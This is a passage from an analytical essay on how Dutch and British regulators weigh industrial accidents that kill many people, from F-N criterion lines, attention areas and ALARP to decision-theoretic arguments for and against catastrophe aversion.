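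He also showed that a fixed line is hard to reconcile with expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. Suppose a site has a 1 in 100 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people and a 1 in 10,000 chance of one that kills 100, and a regulator finds this barely acceptable. The curve at ten deaths counts both accidents, so F is 0.0101. Suppose engineers then make every accident kill only 10 people, while the total frequency stays the same. F at ten deaths is still 0.0101, so the site is still barely acceptable under a line drawn through that point. Both verdicts can be right only if an accident that kills 100 people is no worse than one that kills 10.

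He still thought the lines were useful as rough practical tools. He objected to dropping them and looking only at expected deaths, because expected deaths from rare events are usually negligible and are unlikely to reflect the anxiety that large accidents cause. On this view, the number of deaths in an accident is a proxy for that anxiety. Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for Dutch local governments from a national network of safety experts, similarly says that group risk can serve as a measure of social disruption.

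Disruption is a better defense of the square than public aversion to large numbers, because it is a real harm and may well grow faster than the death toll. But the death toll is a poor measure of disruption. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 killed about 30 people within months, yet more than 100,000 had to leave their homes. Under the Dutch line, it would have counted much the same as a gas explosion with as many immediate deaths. Jongejan notes that the Swiss criterion also covers injuries, pollution and property damage, which counts such harm more directly.

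### Attention areas since 2024

Officials had complained for years that group risk was hard to use before the government changed the rules. According to Ministerie van VROM, two advisory councils found that many people struggled to understand it, partly because it is a curve and not a single number or a contour on a map. The councils also thought it unequal to apply the same value to a simple filling station and a chemical complex with many installations. A later evaluation concluded that the curve did not match how administrators and citizens see risk, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving.

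The Environment and Planning Act, which took effect on January 1, 2024, replaced the test against the line with "attention areas". These are zones around a hazardous activity where an accident could kill people indoors. There are three kinds, each with its own boundary:

- The fire area ends where heat from a burning pool or jet of fuel falls to 10 kilowatts per square meter.
- The explosion area ends where the pressure wave falls to 10 kilopascals or, for a bursting tank of liquefied gas, where the heat falls to 35 kilowatts per square meter.
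- The toxic cloud area ends where people inside a building would survive the gas. For planning decisions it extends no more than 1.5 kilometers, even if the calculated distance is longer.

Within these areas, authorities must still consider group risk, the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, when they allow new buildings or hazardous activities, according to Landelijk Expertisecentrum BrandweerBRZO's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fire service fact sheet. They can use the attention areas, calculate group risk themselves or ask the applicant to do so. Some provinces have kept the old line in their own policies. But authorities don't have to consider group risk inside a "risk area", a zone where a municipality chooses to cluster hazardous activities.

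The ministry responsible for the new rules argues that they bring safety into the discussion while planners can still change the design. The rules also encourage measures that did not affect the calculated curve, such as turning a building so that its escape routes lead away from the hazard, or building good access roads for emergency services.

The drawback is that attention areas contain very little information about probability. In the 2020 guide, any accident more likely than once in a billion years could determine the boundary, although officials were still discussing a cut-off of once in 100 million years. Suppose two sites could each have an accident that kills 100 people, with a frequency of one in a million years at the first and one in 100 million at the second. Neither breaks the individual limit, and their attention areas may be identical. The first site's frequency would have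 been ten times the old orientation value, and the second's a tenth of it. The areas also don't show how many people are inside them. National rules therefore no longer specify how much worse an accident with 100 deaths is than one with ten, and each authority has to decide for itself.

The draft decree *Verzamelbesluit Omgevingswet IenW externe veiligheid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2026) would add toxic cloud areas of 300 meters along the main roads, railways and waterways for hazardous goods, which so far have only fire and explosion areas. Under the rules before 2024, planners there had to consider the emergency response to toxic accidents at distances of up to several kilometers. The draft would also end the automatic building requirements along 271 stretches of road and 51 stretches of railway. Municipalities would decide where to apply them, except for buildings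 such as hospitals, where they would remain compulsory. The duty to weigh group risk would stay. The published draft has blanks where it should cite the advice of the Council of State, the government's legal adviser, and it leaves the starting date to a later royal decree.

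## How have British regulators treated accidents with many deaths?

British regulators have mostly counted a death in a large accident the same as a death in a small one. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main workplace safety regulator, published a single criterion point, which says that an accident killing 50 or more people should happen no more than once in 5,000 years. Engineers extended that point into a line with an exponent of 1, while the Dutch criterion line used an exponent of 2. HSE's concern about large accidents mainly affects how much an operator has to spend on safety and how closely inspectors check its reasoning. In 2007 almost everyone who answered a government consultation wanted societal risk to count in decisions about industrial sites, but by 2018 the government had not agreed to use it in planning.

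### Three bands

The main British rule sets no numerical limit on risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test as ALARP. The phrase gets its meaning from Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), where the court held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes are in "gross disproportion" to the risk it averts.

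HSE devised a framework for applying this test to nuclear power stations in 1988 and extended it to other work in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which HSE still publishes as an account of how it makes decisions. The framework has three bands:

- Intolerable risks are unacceptable whatever the benefits. The activity has to change or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
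- Tolerable risks are ones that people put up with for the sake of the benefits, as long as the operator has made them as low as reasonably practicable.
- Broadly acceptable risks are so low that HSE doesn't usually ask for more, although the legal duty still applies.

HSE considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 intolerable for a member of the public, and a risk below one in a million broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. HSE says these upper limits "rarely bite", because most industries keep risks well below them and a hazard that comes near them usually causes public concern first.

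### Fifty deaths in 5,000 years

The 50-death criterion comes from Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. Parliament discussed studies of the risk to residents there, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. A government advisory committee later endorsed the same limit for the transport of dangerous goods. HSE therefore based the criterion on what one government accepted in one place, rather than on a theory of how bad 50 deaths are.

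HSE meant the criterion to cover a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site, a pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. It warned that the criterion might not suit a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and described its numbers as guidelines to interpret with common sense.

The criterion is stricter than the individual limit only if different accidents would kill different people. If the same 50 neighbors died every time, each would face a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year, which is twice the limit for the public, so the site would already fail the individual limit. The criterion starts to matter when more than 100 people live within reach of an accident and each accident kills only some of them, for instance because the wind direction determines where the gas goes.

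Like the Dutch line, the British limit applies to each site separately. Britain has about 1,400 major hazard sites (O'Donnell, 2009, *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*, an HSE paper). If every site were at the limit, Britain would have an accident with 50 or more deaths about once every three and a half years.

### From a point to a line

A single point doesn't set a limit for accidents that could kill 10 people or 1,000. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on Britain's major chemical hazard regulations, HSE drew a line with an exponent of 1 through the point, giving a limit of 0.01/n. HSE put the boundary of the broadly acceptable band 100 times lower, at 0.0001/n. The table compares both with the old Dutch line.

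| Deaths | Intolerable above (HSE) | Broadly acceptable below (HSE) | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |

At ten deaths, the Dutch line matches the level HSE considered broadly acceptable. At 1,000 deaths, it is 100 times stricter than HSE's broadly acceptable level and 10,000 times stricter than its upper limit.

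HSE's guidance gives little argument for the exponent of 1. It notes that past accidents support its quick screening method's assumption that the F-N curves of actual sites have a steepness of 1. But that is evidence of how often accidents of different sizes happen, not of how often a regulator should allow them.

For sites above the upper line, HSE's policy was not to force operators to reduce a risk that was too high only because of the number of people it could kill. It asked them to take cheap measures voluntarily and to choose safer designs when they replaced worn-out plant. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues suggest in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (2018) that this is why HSE called the top band "uncomfortably high" instead of intolerable.

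Stanley and colleagues, who are safety consultants, use the same line to set targets for single accident scenarios. They start in the middle of the tolerable band for an existing site and at the broadly acceptable boundary for a new one, then divide by ten because a site may have about ten scenarios of similar size. The target for an accident that kills ten people is therefore once in 100,000 years at an existing site and once in a million years at a new one. They found that similar plants sometimes had targets that differed by orders of magnitude for no clear reason. A common mistake was to divide the limit for one person's risk by the number of people exposed.

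### Where extra weight comes in

British law allows extra weight for accidents with many deaths in the test of gross disproportion. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which instructs the staff who assess operators' safety reports, any judgment about disproportion should reflect the prospect of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". An operator with 1,000 neighbors may therefore have to pay for a precaution that an operator with five neighbors could refuse.

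HSE's ALARP guidance expresses the extra weight on accidents with many deaths as a factor that multiplies the value of preventing a death. In 2008, HSE set that value at about £1.65 million. With a factor of 2, an operator has to accept any precaution that costs up to £3.3 million per death prevented, and with a factor of 10, the highest suggested, the limit is £16.5 million. The Dutch line gives much more extra weight, since its exponent of 2 amounts to a factor of 1,000 for an accident with 1,000 deaths. A factor of 10 for such an accident, compared with 1 for a single death, corresponds to an exponent of about 1.3. HSE never settled how the factor should rise between 1 and 10.

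The value that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) places on preventing a death does not itself depend on how many people die together. In 2001, HSE doubled this value for deaths from cancer, because it believed people would pay more to avoid them, and made no other exception.

Whether the factor rewards an operator for avoiding large accidents depends on how inspectors measure risk. HSE's earlier measure was a "risk integral", a weighted total over all the accidents a site could have. In its original form, an analyst multiplies F(n) by n for every number of deaths and adds up the results, so an accident that kills 10 people counts 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 times and one that kills 1,000 counts 500,500 times. Hirst (1998), who also helped devise HSE's screening method, showed that such a total is an expected-utility rule with its own weights. Here the weights are n(n + 1)/2, which grow with an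 exponent close to 2 for large accidents. Anyone who uses the integral therefore chooses a degree of catastrophe aversion, even if the criterion line on the same graph has an exponent of 1.

HSE's ALARP guidance uses a milder version. It puts the upper boundary at about 500,000 on the risk integral, or 75,000 millionths of an expected death per year. A site would have that many expected deaths if accidents killing n or more people had a yearly frequency of 0.01/n, up to 1,000 deaths. The same site would score about 500,000 on the risk integral if each accident were counted as its death toll raised to the power of about 1.4.

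Suppose site A has an accident that kills one person once every 100 years on average, and site B has one that kills 1,000 people once every 100,000 years. Both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, which is 13% of the boundary. Measured by the risk integral, A is at 2% of the boundary and B is at 32%. HSE's software calculated both measures, but the guidance told inspectors to rely on expected deaths because research had cast doubt on explicitly weighting accidents by size. Under that advice, A and B would get the same factor, regardless of how the deaths were grouped.

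Inspectors could still treat B differently. The guidance allowed them to use the largest possible death toll to decide how thorough a site's risk assessment had to be. Safety reports also had to include rare accidents with many deaths. Such accidents could therefore receive more scrutiny, but this would not necessarily lead to extra safety measures.

### The 2007 consultation

Since 1999, operators of the most hazardous sites have had to report how many people an accident could harm. HSE used these reports to estimate societal risk around all major hazard sites and found about 50 that exceeded the 50-death criterion. HSE's planning advice could not deal with this, because HSE considered the people who would move into a new development but not those who already lived nearby. An explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London in 2005 made the issue more urgent.

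HSE ran the consultation for the government from April to July 2007 and received 94 responses. HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, a summary of the responses, reports that 97% of those who answered the question wanted societal risk to count in the control of hazardous sites, and 96% wanted planning authorities to consider it. Most replies came from organizations, including 18 local authorities and 17 employers, and only eight from members of the public.

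The replies also did not show support for an exponent above 1. Respondents raised the question of whether to include a "scale aversion factor", meaning extra weight for larger accidents, but HSE left this and other technical questions for later. Someone can want a limit on societal risk and still count every death equally.

HSE then set up one group of academics, industry specialists and officials to advise on the calculations, and another of local planning authorities. Three planning authorities volunteered for trials around seven hazardous sites. In these trials, HSE estimated societal risk for the current population and for the population once the authorities had carried out their development plans.

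Two reviews for the project considered whether to give extra weight to accidents with many deaths. The first found little evidence that people object to large death tolls as such, but found that they react more strongly to accidents that they dread, that suggest future danger, or that they can blame on a company or the government. The second found some support for considering an accident's scale in the overall decision, but concluded that on balance scale should be left out of the numerical estimate of risk. The sample criterion lines in O'Donnell's paper therefore include no extra weight.

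O'Donnell also mentions that developers could exploit weighted totals by "salami slicing". Suppose a developer wants to house 1,000 people where a single accident would kill them all. With an exponent of 1.4, that accident has a weight of about 15,800. If the developer instead makes ten applications for 100 people each, and the authority assesses each one alone, the weights are about 630 each and 6,300 in total, so the same houses appear 2.5 times less dangerous. With an exponent of 1, splitting the application makes no difference.

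HSE planned to introduce the new system in 2010 or 2011, if other government departments agreed. Stanley and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there was still no agreement to use societal risk in land use planning, though in their experience it played a part in some cases, such as schools and hospitals. They also reported that the chemical industry worried strict criteria would put British companies at a disadvantage abroad. Stricter planning advice would also have left less land for housing.

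HSE's current method still starts from individual risk. It draws three zones around a site. At the outer edges of the inner, middle and outer zones, a typical resident's yearly chance of receiving a "dangerous dose", which would kill about 1% of the people exposed, is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million. HSE's advice to planners depends on the zone and the type of building. It advises against ordinary housing in the inner zone, primary schools in the inner and middle zones, and large hospitals and football grounds in all three.

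HSE's planning advice uses thresholds for the number of people at risk. In the inner zone around a hazardous site, an office building with fewer than 100 workers and fewer than three floors is acceptable, but a larger one is not. HSE also treats a larger number of people at risk as a reason for greater concern when it considers asking the government to take over a planning decision. But its online tool doesn't take account of earlier gradual building around a site. HSE leaves that to local planners, who make the final decision.

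### Nuclear plants and railways

The Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a separate target for large accidents in the 2014 edition of its *Safety Assessment Principles*. At any one site, accidents that would kill 100 or more people, including later deaths from radiation, should have a total frequency below 1 in 100,000 a year. Below 1 in 10 million a year, inspectors need not press for further improvements. HSE's line for chemical sites would allow an accident with 100 deaths once in 10,000 years, so the nuclear limit is ten times stricter.

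The nuclear target is a single point, not a steeper line, so an accident that kills 100,000 people counts the same as one that kills 100. The target also includes cancer deaths that might occur decades later and that no one could trace to the accident, whereas analysts of chemical accidents mostly count immediate deaths.

The rail industry once gave extra weight to large accidents but no longer does. Railtrack, which owned the tracks until 2002, used a higher value for preventing deaths in accidents that could kill many people. The industry's current guide, *Taking Safe Decisions*, from the Rail Safety and Standards Board, uses the same value for each death prevented, however many people die together. Under the guide, preventing one crash with 30 deaths is worth as much as preventing 30 separate deaths at level crossings. The guide's approach agrees with a survey for London Underground, which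 found little support for placing a higher value on preventing deaths that happen together.

### Different laws, similar results

Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, compared British and Dutch risk regulation and found that the laws differed widely but land use around hazardous sites and the resulting levels of risk were similar. In Britain, an operator who meets every numerical limit can still break the law by refusing a reasonable precaution. Dutch law relies more on fixed limits, so operators know in advance what is allowed.

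For an accident with 50 deaths, the Dutch line was 500 times stricter than the British one, so the two countries should have looked very different if the exponent had determined the outcome. But Dutch authorities could exceed their line if they gave reasons, and HSE did not enforce its own. Both countries did keep homes away from places where individual risk was high, which also limits how many people an accident can kill. HSE's *Review of significance of societal risk*, a study of large petrol depots, concluded that strict zones like these would make further controls on societal risk unnecessary.

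Ale's comparison is therefore good evidence that an exponent matters little when nobody enforces it and individual limits keep people away from hazardous sites, but it can't show what a binding line with an exponent of 2 would have done. About 50 British sites exceeded even the much looser British criterion, so a binding Dutch line would probably have forced expensive changes at many sites.

Individual limits also do little when a hazard threatens a very large number of people at low individual risk. Whether the million people face independent risks or live below one dam, each person's risk is at the edge of HSE's broadly acceptable band. HSE did not intend its criterion for dams, but if we apply the line 0.01/n anyway, both hazards exceed the limit by similar factors, 63 for the independent risks and 100 for the dam. Under the Dutch line, which starts at ten deaths, the independent risks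 are at about 1% of the limit, while the dam exceeds it by a factor of a billion.

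## Does decision theory justify extra weight for deaths that come together?

A regulator can rationally give extra weight to deaths that come together, but doing so sometimes means overruling what every person at risk would choose. The Dutch exponent of 2 and the British exponent of 1 grew out of particular cases, such as filling stations and Canvey Island. Decision theorists and welfare economists disagree about which attitude a planner ought to have, and neutrality, aversion and acceptance all have serious defenders.

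Rheinberger and Treich compare the three attitudes with an example from the economist Peter Diamond. Call the two people in it Ann and Bob. A fair coin decides who lives, in one of three ways:

- Shared fate: both live if the coin lands heads, and both die if it lands tails.
- Lottery: Bob dies on heads and Ann dies on tails, so exactly one of them dies.
- Fixed victim: Bob dies either way.

The expected number of deaths is one in every case. Under shared fate and the lottery, Ann and Bob each have a one-in-two chance of living, so these cases differ only in how the deaths are grouped. Exactly one person dies under both the lottery and the fixed victim, so those cases differ only in who bears the risk. A catastrophe-averse planner prefers the lottery to shared fate, and a catastrophe-accepting planner has the opposite preference.

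### Why grouping might not matter

If Ann and Bob care only about their own survival, neither has a reason to prefer the lottery to shared fate. A planner who calls shared fate worse has to accept that an option can be worse without being worse for anyone. This objection relies on the ex ante Pareto principle, which treats two options as equally good if everyone's prospects beforehand are equally good under both.

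The economist John Harsanyi built a theorem on this principle in 1955. As *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey 2009) explains it, a planner who maximizes expected social utility and respects each person's expected utility has to rank options by a weighted sum of those utilities. The proof for deaths is short. Let W(k) be the value the planner puts on an outcome with k deaths, whoever dies. Shared fate is worth the average of W(0) and W(2), and the lottery is worth W(1). If the planner has to be indifferent between them, W(1) lies halfway between W(0) and W(2), so the second death is as bad as the first. If some other people are certain to die however the coin lands, the same comparison shows that each additional death is as bad as the one before it. The planner therefore minimizes expected deaths, which means an aversion exponent of 1.

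Harsanyi also imagined someone choosing behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member of the population they will turn out to be. That person's chance of dying is the expected number of deaths divided by the population. With one expected death among a million people, the chance is one in a million whether the risks are independent or everyone lives below the same dam, so a self-interested chooser would be indifferent between the two.

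Harsanyi's rule also treats the lottery and the fixed victim as equally good. Diamond thought this was wrong, because the lottery at least gives Bob a chance. Fleurbaey reports the philosopher John Broome's reply that having had a fair chance can be part of a person's utility. A utilitarian could then prefer the lottery and still count every death equally.

### Why grouped deaths might be worse

Weighting an accident that kills n people by n^g, with g above 1, requires a planner to reject one of Harsanyi's two assumptions. Keeney's *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) studies planners who apply expected utility theory directly to the number of deaths, without first evaluating each person's prospects. If such a planner is catastrophe averse, the utility function is concave, like a risk-averse person's utility function over wealth, so each further death lowers utility by more than the one before.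 Weighting accidents by n^g gives one such function.

The axioms of expected utility theory permit such a function but give no reason to adopt it. Fleurbaey suspects that catastrophe avoidance appeals to people because they worry that a disaster would endanger later generations. He would count those generations among the people affected. Once the planner does this, Fleurbaey sees no reason to overrule people who all share a risk and would all choose to take it.

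Bommier and Zuber (2008) proposed a formula that can express aversion, which Rheinberger and Treich apply to the coin. For each outcome, the planner computes

(1/ε) × [1 − (1 − εu₁)(1 − εu₂)…]

where u is each person's utility, here 1 for living and 0 for dying, and ε sets the attitude to catastrophe. The planner then averages over the possible outcomes. If ε is positive, each death is worse than the one before by a constant factor, 1/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.001, that is only 0.1% worse each time. But an accident that kills 1,000 people then counts 1.7 times as much as 1,000 single deaths, and one that kills 10,000 counts about 2,200 times as much as 10,000 single deaths. A value that looks cautious for accidents at a chemical plant can therefore let the largest disasters dominate every decision.

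The formula also affects how much weight later generations get. Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli (2008), in *Shared Destinies and the Measurement of Social Risk Equity*, note that Bommier and Zuber used catastrophe avoidance to justify discounting those generations' welfare. If humanity might die out, a distant generation exists only in possible futures where many people have already lived, and a catastrophe-averse planner gives less weight to extra lives in those futures.

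The philosopher Lara Buchak rejects Harsanyi's other assumption, expected utility. In her risk-weighted theory, a chooser starts with the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each successive improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p², a one-in-two chance gets a weight of a quarter. Under shared fate, the worst outcome is no survivors and two people have a one-in-two chance of surviving together, so shared fate scores 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The lottery always leaves one survivor, so it scores 1. The planner therefore prefers the lottery, even though the second death is exactly as bad as the first.

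This result depends on applying the theory to the number of survivors. If the planner applies it separately to Ann's and Bob's prospects and then adds the scores, each person gets 0.25 under both arrangements, so the grouping makes no difference. Buchak's theory is about how one person may rationally choose, so it doesn't settle which way a planner should apply it.

A risk-averse weighting of probabilities does not easily justify a steep criterion line either. With r(p) = p², the planner roughly doubles the weight of every rare accident, whatever its size, so an accident that kills n people with a small probability p counts as about 2np. An accident with 10 deaths and a probability of 1 in 10,000 scores 0.002, and so does one with 1,000 deaths and a probability of one in a million. The line therefore still has an exponent of 1. To get the Dutch exponent of 2, the planner has to treat a disaster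 of probability p as if its probability were √p. The accident then counts as n√p, and capping that number gives p ≤ C/n². But this planner treats a one-in-a-million chance as one in a thousand, which few people would defend as a considered attitude to risk.

### Why a shared fate might be better

In Schelling's example, a family of four must choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective. The expected number of deaths is one whether or not they share a plane, but if they fly together, none of them will have to mourn another. The family would choose to fly together, so a planner who books them on one plane does not override their preferences.

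A follower of Harsanyi can accept Schelling's conclusion by counting grief as a harm to the survivors, so Schelling's argument is compatible with neutrality about the number of deaths. It fails when the people at risk are strangers to one another, because 1,000 unconnected deaths leave as many mourners whether they happen together or one at a time.

Gajdos and colleagues think people may also care about how many others share their fate. They describe five passengers on a sinking ship, whose captain can choose between two plans. Each passenger's chance of dying is the same under both plans. Both plans also have a one-half chance of no deaths, a one-quarter chance of one death and a one-quarter chance of three deaths. Under the first plan, only one passenger could die alone. Under the second, two passengers could, each with half the first plan's chance. If it matters whether people die alone,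 the planner needs to know more than each person's risk and the distribution of the death toll. Gajdos and colleagues suggest that people may prefer dying with others to dying alone, but only if the number of others is not large.

Fleurbaey prefers shared fate because it avoids inequality. For each possible outcome, he asks what utility level would be just as good if everyone had it. Suppose the planner calculates this level by averaging the square roots of people's utilities and squaring the result. One person alive and one dead is then as good as both having a utility of 0.25. The planner ranks options by the expected value of this equal level, which is 0.25 for the lottery and 0.5 for shared fate.

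He derives the rule from three conditions:

- If one option leads to a worse outcome than another whatever happens, it is worse.
- If everyone fares equally in every possible outcome, the planner follows the prospects that everyone prefers.
- If there is no risk, making everyone better off is an improvement.

To defend the first condition, Fleurbaey imagines an adviser who shares the planner's values and knows how the coin will land. If the adviser would recommend the same option in either case, the planner doesn't need to wait for the advice. He also describes a climate change that will benefit either the high latitudes or the low ones, at the other's expense. The final distribution of well-being is worse in both scenarios, but a planner who looks only at prospects would call the change harmless, because nobody knows which region will lose and so nobody's prospects are worse.

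When the outcomes are life and death, the inequality argument has a consequence that few safety regulators would accept. In the example, the first death lowers the equal level from 1 to 0.25, and the second lowers it from 0.25 to 0, so saving Bob is worth only a third as much if Ann is dead as if she is alive.

Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, uses a food safety example to show that concern about inequality and concern about catastrophe can lead to opposite policies. Three people drink raw milk, and regulation would cost each of them just enough that a utilitarian is indifferent about introducing it. If contamination would either kill all three or harm nobody, a planner who minds only unequal outcomes sees no reason to regulate, while one who minds only catastrophes does. If contamination is certain to kill exactly one of them, chosen at random, the first planner has a reason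 to regulate and the second does not. Bovens thinks avoiding catastrophe may matter more if the worst outcome is death, and avoiding inequality may matter more if it is a ruinous medical bill.

### Scoring the coin toss

Some of the rules that Rheinberger and Treich compare are prioritarian, which means they give extra weight to people who are badly off. Ex ante prioritarian rules apply that weight to each person's chances beforehand, and ex post prioritarian rules apply it to how each person ends up. A transformed rule also applies another function to the average for the whole group.

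The table uses the square root for the extra weight. The transformed rules either square the group average, as in the example of Fleurbaey's rule, or take its square root. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Rule | Shared fate | Lottery | Fixed victim | Attitude to catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Ex ante prioritarian | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | Neutral |
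| Ex post prioritarian | 1 | 1 | 1 | Neutral |
| Transformed, squared | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Accepting |
| Transformed, square root | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | Averse |
| Bommier and Zuber, ε = 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Averse |
| Bommier and Zuber, ε = −0.5 | 1.25 | 1 | 1 | Accepting |
| Risk-weighted number of survivors | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | Averse |

Of these rules, only ex ante prioritarianism favors the fair lottery over the fixed victim, and it is neutral about whether deaths are grouped. So a planner who wants to be fair beforehand and also avoid catastrophes would have to combine rules.

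The transformed rules give very little extra weight to most industrial accidents, because they depend on the share of the population that dies. In a population of a million, an accident that kills 1,000 people is 0.025% worse than 1,000 single deaths under the square-root version, and 0.05% less bad under the squared version. The difference becomes large only when most of the population dies. If all million die, the disaster is twice as bad as a million single deaths under the square-root version, and half as bad under the squared version. The old Dutch line in effect makes an accident with 1,000 deaths 1,000 times as bad as 1,000 single deaths. To justify that, a planner needs a steep function of the death toll itself.

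In a simple model from Rheinberger and Treich's paper, a catastrophe-averse planner spends more than a utilitarian on reducing the harm from a given risk. But the planner won't necessarily spend more when the same expected deaths become more tightly grouped, because that depends on how quickly the planner's aversion changes as the death toll rises.

### What the extra weight costs

Under every rule that distinguishes shared fate from the lottery, the value of saving one person depends on what happens to others. Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*, give an example with three people, Joe, Jane and Sally. A disaster has a one-in-four chance of happening, and it will kill Joe unless the government protects him. The planner adds up everyone's utility, which is 10 for a living person and 5 for a dead one who leaves money to heirs, and takes the logarithm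 of the total. If Jane and Sally would also die in the disaster, protecting Joe is worth 0.25 × (ln 20 − ln 15), or about 0.072. If they would survive, it is worth 0.25 × (ln 30 − ln 25), or about 0.046. Joe's risk is the same in both cases and the policy does nothing for Jane or Sally, but protecting him is worth 58% more if they would also die.

Someone who is averse to catastrophes can reply that a death in a large disaster is supposed to count for more. It is harder to explain why people who are safe in any event should make a difference. Suppose a planner maximizes the expected square root of the number of survivors and has two options for Ann and Bob. The first is shared fate, with a 50% chance that both live and a 50% chance that both die. The second has an 80% chance that exactly one of them lives and a 20% chance that neither does. If the planner counts only Ann and Bob, the second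 option wins by 0.80 to 0.71. If the planner also counts 100 people who are safe under both options, the first wins by 10.05 to 10.04, even though nothing has changed for Ann or Bob.

Fleurbaey admits that his own approach has this drawback, which could force planners to consider how well past generations lived. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) finds only two versions of his approach that can ignore the dead, the utilitarian sum and a formula that multiplies utilities. The second works only if utilities stay within certain limits. Bommier and Zuber's formula also multiplies, so people whose fate is certain drop out of the comparison. But people whose fate depends on the same event as Joe's would still affect the value of protecting him.

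The other problem is that the planner may have to overrule everyone. Suppose shared fate now gives Ann and Bob a 70% chance of both living, while the lottery still gives each a 50% chance. Both would choose shared fate, but the planner who uses the square-root version values the lottery at 0.71 and shared fate at 0.70, and so picks the lottery. A catastrophe-accepting planner can make the opposite mistake. Suppose an option has a 20% chance that both live and an 80% chance that exactly one does, chosen at random, so each person has a 60% chance of living. The planner who uses the squared version values this option at 0.4 and ordinary shared fate at 0.5, and so picks shared fate, which gives each person only a 50% chance.

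Fleurbaey defends overruling people in the second case because their separate prospects leave out the foreseeable inequality that one of them will probably die while the other lives. The averse planner can't use that defense. When Ann and Bob share a fate, there is no inequality for their prospects to leave out, and the planner overrules them simply for being willing to take a risk together. Fleurbaey considers this paternalism hard to justify. This is a good objection to aversion based on the death toll alone, though it assumes that Ann and Bob are the only people affected. If a disaster would also harm others, those people's interests could justify overruling Ann and Bob.

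### Why sharing risk can make disasters more likely

Regulators also want to share risk fairly, and this can conflict with avoiding catastrophes. Keeney proved that the two aims always conflict when people's risks are independent. The outline of the proof starts with two people whose probabilities of dying are p₁ and p₂, where p₁ is larger. Both die with probability p₁p₂. If a planner moves a small amount of risk, δ, from the first person to the second without reversing their order, this becomes

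(p₁ − δ)(p₂ + δ) = p₁p₂ + δ(p₁ − p₂ − δ)

The last term is positive, so a double death is now more likely. Expected deaths are still p₁ + p₂, so the chance that neither dies must rise by the same amount, and the chance that exactly one dies must fall by twice as much. This is a mean-preserving spread, so the death toll has become more catastrophic.

Bernard and colleagues extend the proof to any number of people. Deaths among everyone else are independent of what happens to these two, so including them doesn't change which of the two distributions is more catastrophic. A planner can equalize everyone's risk through a series of such transfers, and each transfer makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic.

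Suppose a planner can distribute one expected death among 100 people in two ways. The first puts all the risk on one person, who is certain to die. The second gives everyone an independent 1% chance of dying, which means a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance that one person does and a 26% chance that two or more do. A catastrophe-averse planner has to prefer the first. This is a serious objection to catastrophe aversion as a general principle, since most safety rules exist partly to prevent anyone from bearing that much risk.

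However, the objection depends on the risks being independent. If the 100 people draw lots and exactly one dies, each person has a 1% chance of dying and the death toll is always one. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, separate the fairness of a process from the fairness of its result. Drawing lots is a fair process, but one person still dies while 99 live. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, examined which of six conditions for fairness between two people a planner can satisfy together. Rheinberger and Treich quote a stronger conclusion from Lichtenstein and colleagues (1990), that a planner can have only one of three things: the fewest deaths, equal risk or no catastrophes. This is too strong as a general claim, because drawing lots can achieve all three if one death is unavoidable.

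### When the risks are linked

Bernard and colleagues examine how much the link between people's risks matters, using an example with two people and eight equally likely states of the world. At first, the first person dies in four states and the second in two. They die together in one state, which makes the risks independent. A planner then shifts a one-in-eight risk of death from the first person to the second, so that each dies in three states. How catastrophic the result is depends on which states each person dies in.

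| Arrangement | First person dies | Second person dies | Both die | Exactly one dies | Neither dies | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 |
| Equal risk, one state in common | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | −0.07 |
| Equal risk, no states in common | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | −0.6 |
| Equal risk, all states in common | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0 | 5 of 8 | 1 |

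The three equal arrangements are equally fair before the outcome is known. If the two people die together in just one state, the planner has gained fairness without changing the distribution of the death toll. If they never die together, the planner has gained fairness and made the toll less catastrophic. The toll is more catastrophic than at the start only if they die in the same three states.

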